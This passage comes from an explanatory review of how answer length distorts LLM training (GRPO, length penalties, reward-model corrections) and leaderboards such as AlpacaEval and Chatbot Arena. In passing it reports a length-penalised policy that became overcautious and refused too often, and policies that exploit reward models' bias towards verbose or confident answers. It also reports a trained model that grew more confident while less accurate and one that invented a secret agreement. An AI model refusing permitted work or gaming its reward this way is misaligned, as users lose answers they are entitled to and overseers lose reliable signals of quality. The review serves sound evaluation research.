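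*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, because right and wrong answers generally balance out, but larger in GSPO, a successor that uses the probability of whole answers.

Developers disagree about what should replace the division. DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. If a group has one right answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 1,000, the wrong answer makes up 91% of the tokens and dominates the update. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither rule is fully satisfactory. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), DAPO's rule consistently produced longer outputs than GRPO's, but not reliably higher accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when outputs get longer but accuracy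 doesn't improve.

Length can also grow uncontrollably for reasons unrelated to averaging. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a model writes text and learns from the probabilities a stronger model assigns to it. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) describes runs in which repeated tokens received higher rewards than ordinary ones. Once repetition became common enough, outputs grew abruptly towards the length limit.

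### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Most of the GRPO evidence concerns reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues had the model work through each problem between markers before giving its answer, rewarded only a correct final answer, and measured the length of the whole output. In an assistant that hides its reasoning, this growth would make responses slower and more expensive, but would not necessarily give users more to read.

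According to Li and colleagues, responses grow longer in RLHF because the policy exploits the reward model's bias towards verbose answers, and in training with automatically checked answers because more reasoning slightly raises the chance of being right. In their chat experiment, described earlier, GRPO doubled the length of the visible answers. The GRPO objective they print does not divide by length. If their code matches it, the doubling came from the reward model or the data, and Dr. GRPO would not have prevented it.

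The mathematics directly connects reasoning length to the training of the visible answer in one way. If a model writes its reasoning and answer as a single sequence, GRPO divides by their combined length. Adding 900 tokens of reasoning to a wrong 100-token answer therefore cuts the penalty on each token of the answer to a tenth. This weakens the correction of a bad answer but gives the model no particular reason to make the visible part longer.

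These GRPO studies provide no direct evidence that longer reasoning leads to longer answers, because they report only the combined length of the two. The Nemotron 3 Nano run mentioned earlier mostly lengthened the reasoning, which suggests that reasoning can grow without a similar increase in answer length.

Any accuracy lost by shortening the reasoning is easy to measure because the problems have known answers. Li and colleagues compared plain GRPO with two alternatives, a fixed cut-off of 4,000 tokens and their rescaled reward.

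| Training | AIME 2024, hard problems | MATH500, easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% (12,885 tokens) | 87.2% (5,788 tokens) |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5% (3,419) | 86.5% (1,438) |
| Rescaled reward | 44.0% (8,760) | 88.7% (2,405) |

The fixed cut-off removed three quarters of the tokens on the easier problems with almost no loss in performance, but on the hard ones it removed reasoning that the model needed.

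## What a length correction does to confidence and accuracy

Training a model to write shorter answers can make it less accurate and more confident, even on questions that need only a few words, as *Reward Bias Substitution* reports from a training experiment. The title refers to a correction that stops a model from exploiting length but pushes it towards another feature unrelated to quality, such as sounding confident.

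### Training with a length penalty

The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The reward was the score from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Llama reward model, minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each value with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run. At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, and answers could have at most 256 tokens.

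They then gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the model also had to state the probability that its answer was correct.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
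| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the changes at λ = 8. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with it. Most of that increase came from accuracy, which fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04.

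The researchers suggest that the penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. They cite experiments in which reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher confidence number, but they didn't check whether this happened in their own runs. Their explanation would also account for the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. A TriviaQA answer is usually just a name or a date, so the model can't have failed for lack of space. It may have refused more questions, which would count as wrong answers, but the researchers didn't measure refusals. They mention an earlier experiment in which a policy trained with a length penalty became overcautious and refused too often.

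The strength of the penalty matters too. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, although the 256-token limit may have restricted this growth. At λ = 4, the penalty roughly cancelled the growth, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be statistically clear. Clear harm appeared at λ = 8, where answers became 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence against pushing answers below their original length than against undoing the growth that training causes.

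The experiment also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. With four seeds at λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. A larger model might have more ways to shorten an answer without losing anything.

### Possible outcomes of a correction

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by whether they raise or lower the true quality of the trained policy's answers, and whether they also change some other feature that is irrelevant to quality.

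| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution because accuracy fell and stated confidence rose. They treat TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of quality and confidence as irrelevant to it. Someone who sees the four-point rise in confidence as a side effect of a damaged model could reasonably call the same result overcorrection.

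Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes something that makes answers better. To tell which, a developer can apply part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably carrying useful information.

A length correction fitted to human preferences may also have different side effects from one fitted to an AI judge's preferences, even if each removes the correlation between preference and length in its own data.

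### Why tests on fixed answers can't tell these outcomes apart

Most benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

A simplified version of the argument uses three features of an answer: its length ℓ, its confidence *f* and its quality *q*. Suppose the reward model's score is *aℓ* + *bf* + *cq*, although users care only about *q*. Suppose also that the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, with each feature measured in standard deviations. The optimal policy then has the same distribution with a different average. Removing *aℓ* from the score changes the policy's average confidence and quality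 by

$$\Delta f=-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Corr}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\ell,f),\qquad \Delta q=-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Corr}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\ell,q)$$

Both correlations are taken across the starting model's answers, so the same correction can have different effects on different starting models. The table applies when *a* = β.

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Effect of the correction |
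|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | Quality rises by 0.3 (success) |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | Quality and confidence both rise by 0.3 (contaminated success) |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | Quality falls by 0.3 and confidence rises by 0.3 (harmful substitution) |
| 0.3 | 0 | Quality falls by 0.3 (overcorrection) |

A developer could use the same reward model, correction and test set in all four cases and get identical test scores. The correction also leaves the reward for confidence, *b*, unchanged. Confidence rises in two cases only because the starting model's shorter answers sound more confident and the correction removes the policy's incentive to avoid them.

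Such correlations exist in real models. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from an existing dataset, in which eight models replied to Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post, so pressure for brevity might favour flattery. But the same models' separate verdicts on whether the poster was in the wrong, also in the dataset, had no reliable link with length. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often models abandoned an answer when a user questioned it.

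The proof shows that benchmark scores can't guarantee a successful correction, but they can still be informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of label noise. Their benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results.

A second theorem shows what additional measurements are enough. The tester has to optimise one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare the quality and every irrelevant feature of their answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, nobody can measure true quality directly or list every irrelevant feature, so a tester can rule out substitution only among the features they measured.

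The researchers recommend that developers try best-of-N or a short training run with at least two starting models from different families, and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. A corrected reward model may therefore seem to cause less exploitation only because it changes the policy less.

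### Re-testing a published correction

The researchers tested Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the average score at each length, on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. Each model chose the best of 64 answers written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Calibration nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across all AlpacaEval prompts, as intended. The results among answers to the same prompt were much less consistent.

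| Reward model | Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts | Win rate against uncorrected choices | Correlation within maths problems | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.30 → 0.02 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 48.7% | 0.03 → 0.15 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.02 → 0.11 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
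| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01 → 0.13 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02 → 0.07 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After the correction, all four recent models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval. This is probably because the trend between length and score was steeper across prompts than within them, so subtracting the across-prompt trend overcorrected for length within each prompt. On maths problems, the same four models favoured longer answers after the correction. This could happen if hard problems get long answers with low scores, because the method would then treat the low scores as a penalty for length.

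Most of the effects on quality were small. The length-adjusted win rates were all within two points of 50%, and only the Allen Institute model lost much maths accuracy. The researchers used the method's default strength and didn't test whether a weaker correction would have worked better. They also didn't measure confidence here, so they can't say whether the two clear losses on AlpacaEval were overcorrection or substitution. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, calibrated scores improved policies trained with DPO, which is still good evidence that the method can help. Three of the five researchers who ran the re-test also co-wrote the paper that introduced a competing method, though they report that that method failed on the Allen Institute model too.

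*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including many of the length corrections described earlier. None reported enough to establish a fully successful correction. Five showed a drop in quality in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence comes from the re-test. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features, and the other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None of the works measured the confidence of the resulting policies. Many of the corrections may have worked, but the evidence is too incomplete to show it.

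Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the review counts Park and colleagues' regulariser for DPO among the five failures because its win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant. With 256 comparisons per policy, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 80 tests. But they tested several settings, so one result like this is weak evidence of harm.

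### Uncertain models write longer answers

A developer can also shorten answers by asking for brevity in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The effect on accuracy depends partly on why the model was writing long answers.

One reason is uncertainty. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) calls it verbosity compensation when a model gives a wordy answer where a concise one would do, and finds that models are usually less certain when they do this. In all four models it examined, uncertainty was higher for longer answers and rose sharply at around three tokens. When a model is confident, a word that carries the answer is clearly the most likely first token. When it is uncertain, the probabilities are more even, and it may start with a safe but uninformative word, for example by repeating the question. A sentence usually can't end there, so the model has to keep writing.

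In this account, uncertainty causes the length, so removing the extra words would not give the model the knowledge it lacks. It could even remove a sign of that uncertainty. Readers don't seem to use this sign, though, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when the explanations were longer.

### When asking for brevity improves accuracy

The largest reported benefit of brevity comes from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026). Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then gave these problems to three small and four large models, using three kinds of prompt. The standard prompt set no length limit for most problems. The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words for maths problems, or a letter and one sentence for multiple-choice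 questions. The third prompt asked for only the answer.

With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while their median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. With the answer-only prompt, the large models scored 61.7%, so writing out a little reasoning seems to have helped. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

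The 26-point gain greatly overstates the benefit for an ordinary set of questions. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly with the standard prompt, so almost any change of prompt would probably have improved their scores. He also chose the four large models partly because they tended to overelaborate, and he describes the result as an upper bound. The 115 problems make up 7.7% of the total. He did not test brevity on the rest, but if it had no effect there, the 26-point gain would add about 2 points overall.

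The prompts also differed in more than length.

| Benchmark | Problems | Small models' lead, standard prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

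For the multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM), the brief prompt asked for a letter, but the standard prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer". The scoring program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter. A large model that explained the right option without naming its letter, or reached the 512-token limit first, would therefore have failed with the standard prompt but might have passed with the brief one. BoolQ's standard prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and BoolQ is the only benchmark where the small models' lead did not shrink. Hakim suggests instead that the lead held because questions about a passage need more elaboration, but neither BoolQ prompt left room for much.

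He checked 200 randomly chosen answers, and the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But any misread answers would be concentrated among the 115 problems, because he selected those for low scores. The two reversals in favour of large models are also based on very few problems. On GSM8K, a lead of 7.7 points is one problem out of 13.

### When asking for brevity increases misinformation

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found that brevity had the opposite effect in *Phare*, a safety benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard. They asked 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish, some based on reliable sources and others on satirical articles and misleading posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. There was no such plan, but one model named Italy and invented a secret agreement to explain the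 deployment.

Le Jeune and colleagues compared several neutral system prompts, such as an instruction to answer the user's questions, with several that asked for brief answers. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was accurate. The concise prompts made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Because the researchers varied the wording of both kinds of prompt, a single badly phrased instruction can't explain the result.

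In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's summary of these results, Dora (2025) proposes that a rebuttal needs space because the model has to reject the premise, explain the mistake and give the correct information, while a false answer can be one word. That may be part of the explanation, but a rebuttal can also be short, such as "There was no such plan." A request to answer in a few words may imply that a short answer exists, which would make the model less likely to question the premise. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

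### Why the results differ

The two studies used different kinds of questions. Every problem in Hakim's benchmarks has a correct answer of the kind the question asks for, so extra text after the answer can only leave it unchanged or obscure it. A question with a false premise has no such answer, so the model has to depart from what the user asked for. Brevity could easily help on the first kind of question and hurt on the second. Both studies chose questions that made large effects likely, one by selecting past failures and the other by including misleading premises, so neither shows how brevity affects answers to typical requests.

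A trained penalty can also have wider effects than an instruction. A developer can ask for brevity only on simple factual questions, whereas the penalty in the GRPO experiment changed the model's weights and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, where nobody had complained about long answers. The penalty also gave the model no information about which prompts needed a short answer, while an instruction can specify what the user wants.

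The training experiment and both prompting studies used models that do no hidden reasoning before they answer, so shortening the answer could also remove the steps that led to it. A model with hidden reasoning could check a premise at length and still reply in one sentence. Le Jeune and colleagues expect reasoning models to fail in different ways, but they did not test any.

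## Length in public leaderboards and automatic evaluations

AI judges and human voters both tend to choose longer answers, so a model can rank higher on a leaderboard by writing more. In 2024 two of the best-known leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, began to publish rankings adjusted for length. Many of the win rates in earlier sections come from AlpacaEval's adjusted version. The adjustment estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the leaderboard can separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

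### How AlpacaEval adjusts for length

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because the judge's bias toward long answers was similar to the human preferences in their data. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, however, model developers had a reason to exploit that bias.

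*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how easy this was by adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt, either to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary win rate, followed by the length-controlled one.

| Model | Asked to be concise | No instruction | Asked for detail |
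|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

The request for detail was enough to lift Claude 2.1 above the ordinary win rates that Mixtral and GPT-4 got without it.

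To produce the adjusted figures, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It has three terms, for the models, the lengths and the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

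Here *m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline, ℓ the length of an answer and *s* the standard deviation of the length difference. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and two gives only 0.96. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, which makes the other estimates more precise.

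The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model's first term is −0.3, its φ is 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes its length term 0.76. Ignoring the instruction term, its ordinary win rate is σ(−0.3 + 0.76), or 61%, and its length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.3), or 43%.

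The adjustment changed the rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a Mistral-based open model whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval also compares its adjusted ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people put their own prompts to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the adjustment raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, an increase that is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The comparison also can't show that the adjustment removed the right amount of length's effect, because Chatbot Arena did not yet control for length. If the increase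 is real, it suggests that length had distorted AlpacaEval's ranking more than Arena's, but Arena's voters may also have been giving length too much credit.

A regression like this can be gamed in a new way. A developer could cut answers to a few characters, except on the instructions where the model beats the baseline at a similar length. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short answers and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that had not been manipulated.

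AlpacaEval's baseline is now several generations old, and the benchmark survives mainly as a way to compare training methods on small models.

### Matching lengths instead of adjusting for them

An evaluator can avoid the regression by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. AdapAlpaca, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues used to compare Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, does this with five sets of GPT-4 reference answers, ranging from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. It compares a 150-word answer with a reference from the shortest set and a 700-word answer with one of 600–800 words. Ordinary AlpacaEval would compare both with the same reference, and its references average 363 words.

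Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches with human judgments. They used separate prompts to ask GPT-4 for concise answers, detailed answers, and answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People and an AI judge then compared the answers with both kinds of reference.

| GPT-4's answers | People, ordinary references | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched references | AdapAlpaca |
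|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled figures differ from people's verdicts on the ordinary references by 7 to 24 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. But a gap is expected, since people were comparing answers of different lengths and the adjusted figures are estimates for equal lengths. People's verdicts on length-matched references are a fairer standard. The length-controlled figures differ from those by about 6, 2 and 10 points, and AdapAlpaca's by only about 1. The difference matters in the last row. According to the regression, the elaborate prompt only lengthened GPT-4's answers, but people preferred those answers 59% of the time even against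 references of similar length.

Matching requires GPT-4 to write a reference at every length, but some questions have no good 900-word answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stretching or cutting a reference may change its quality. A padded answer may therefore win against a padded reference. A model that writes 900 words where 50 would do is never compared with the 50-word answer, so it isn't penalized for verbosity. The regression has a similar problem, because it removes any credit for brevity as well as for length.

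### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes, with one score β for each model instead of each answer. In August 2024 the research group that ran it, LMSYS, found some of the results puzzling. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* responded by adding a term for style to the regression:

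$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma^{\top}z\big)$$

The vector *z* describes how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The coefficients γ measure how much each difference affects the vote, and the β scores then rank the models as if the answers had been alike in these respects. For length, the difference is relative to the total:

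$$z_{\text{length}}=\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives about 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but about 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalised each feature so that the coefficients would be comparable.

| What the regression controls for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
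| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression included length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against an equally strong model (σ(0.249)), an advantage of about 43 Elo points. A model that wins 55% of its votes against a rival while always writing that much more would drop to about 49% after the adjustment. Scores are close near the top of the leaderboard, so a shift of this size can move a model several places.

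| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting alone changed the ranks of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini more than controlling for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's rank depends on both how much voters care about each feature and how unusual the model's answers are. The formatting coefficients also include some of the effect of length when the regression omits length.

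### Arena's adjustments in 2025 and 2026

Chatbot Arena has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, and still uses style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. In August 2025, however, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently when models answered using web search. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by default while LMArena studied the difference. A length coefficient estimated from one kind of task may not fit another.

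The 2026 version of Arena's *FAQ* still gives style control as a reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, which is easy to extend with further terms. Arena added two more terms in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when an earlier part of the conversation was written by a model from the same developer. These corrections are easier to justify than one for length, because an answer's position on the screen does not affect its quality.

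Arena has also started to use reward models in place of some voters. Its *Product Changelog* dates the launch of this system, AutoEval, to 30 July 2026. A reward model trained on millions of Arena votes scores a new model's answers, and Arena puts its choices through the usual ranking calculation until enough people have voted. Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with later human results. The early scores are therefore useful forecasts, but a reward model that had learned the voters' preference for length would do just as well on that test. Two weeks before AutoEval, Arena introduced a ranking by factual accuracy, which measures part of the answers' substance directly.

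### What the Llama 4 Maverick episode showed

In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on Chatbot Arena was a different one, labelled "experimental". Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version, and changed its policies. Its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer who wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

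There is little evidence that length won the experimental Maverick its votes, though people often cite the episode as an example of a model winning through long, chatty answers. Arena later extended its style control to count emojis and to classify each reply's tone, from very negative to very positive. The model dropped in the ranking when the regression controlled for these features along with length and formatting. Arena did not publish a separate figure for the effect of length on this model, so the drop could be due more to the cheerful tone or the emojis. In an example of the ranking code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, fitted to votes from April to July 2025 without any style control, the model still came ninth.

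Llama 4 may also have benefited from selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing the model. A developer who tests many versions and publishes the one that scores best will end up with one that suits the voters, even if nobody tried to make it verbose. Controlling for length would correct for this only to the extent that the winning version differed from the others in length.

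### Scale AI's Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, based on a chat application whose registered users can talk to various models. Users are sometimes offered a second answer from a different model and asked which they prefer. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the rest were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

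These are raw win rates, and 2,000 tokens is a large gap, perhaps 1,500 words. Some of the shorter answers were probably refusals, fragments or replies from weaker models. To allow for differences between models, Scale AI fits a Bradley-Terry model with terms for length, formatting and loading time. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from joint second to joint first.

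Scale AI's regression uses the plain difference in tokens, so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts the same as the difference between 500 and 520. In Arena's formula, the first difference is about 17 times larger than the second. Both are reasonable guesses about how people perceive length, and a model's adjusted rank can depend on which one a leaderboard uses.

Scale AI and Arena both sell evaluation services to AI developers, so neither is disinterested. Outsiders can check Arena's work more easily because it publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. Scale AI keeps the votes behind its rankings private to stop developers from tuning models to them, but this also prevents anyone else from refitting the rankings with a different adjustment for length.

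### Whether the adjustment removes real value

These regressions give each model its own score, so a model that is both better and wordier than its rivals doesn't by itself create a large length coefficient. The coefficient comes mainly from variation between prompts, and reflects whether model A does better against model B when A's answer is unusually long.

Those occasions are not random, however. Length and quality have common causes, so the coefficient could be positive even if voters ignored length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. It describes its analysis as observational and proposes randomised trials to measure the effect of length properly.

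Showdown's control for loading time illustrates the problem. Users were more likely to choose answers that took longer to load, though they probably do not enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may take the delay as a sign of careful thought, but also allows that the coefficient may reflect something the regression leaves out. Quality is an obvious candidate, because the slow answers often came from models that reason before they reply, and Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude did better on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra time produced better answers, the adjustment penalised the model for their quality, and controlling for length may do the same to models whose longer answers are better.

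When part of the length effect is deserved, a fair ranking would lie between the ordinary ranking, which gives models that write long answers too much credit, and the length-adjusted ranking, which gives them too little. It could lie beyond the adjusted ranking if voters overlook a real drawback of length, such as the time other people will spend reading the answer. Publishing both rankings at least lets readers see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

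### One coefficient for every user

Arena and Showdown estimate one length coefficient for all their users. If one model writes longer answers than another but they are otherwise equally good, style control will rank them equally. That is reasonable as a judgment of substance, but a person who wants short answers should pick the model that writes them, and someone who likes detail should pick the other. Most people prefer longer answers to some degree, so a shared coefficient has the right sign for most voters, but it will be too large for some and too small for others.

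Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, asked how well Arena's overall ranking describes individual users. They started with a public set of votes by 13,383 people in 2023 and kept the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models for each person and correlated each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for most people.

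The average correlation was much higher, at 0.43, when the same votes were used to compute Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it after each vote. This much agreement should not appear if people's tastes had almost nothing in common with the overall ranking.

Sparse data could explain much of the discrepancy. The average user submitted 59 different prompts, and there were 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. If a model happens to win all of its few comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as that model's score rises, and its final value depends on when the software stops. Elo ratings avoid this problem because each vote moves them by at most 32 points. With so few votes, even a user who agreed exactly with the overall ranking would get a noisy personal ranking. The narrow confidence interval around 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.10) describes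 the average across users, whose individual rankings are still noisy. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the divergence is stable.

Gârbacea and colleagues offer some evidence that part of it is. They trained a model to predict a user's personal ratings from the topics and writing style of that user's prompts. Its error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry scores than when predicting the average for everyone. However, the test used only 18 users, and the researchers chose the model's design based on its results for those same users, which makes the gains look larger than they would be for new users.

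The study did not measure how much each person cares about length. Two users' rankings could differ because one asks for code and the other for stories, even if both like answers of the same length. Adding a separate length term for each user to Arena's regression would measure this more directly, but with a few dozen votes per person the estimates would be very uncertain.

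## Training and steering models to each user's preferred length

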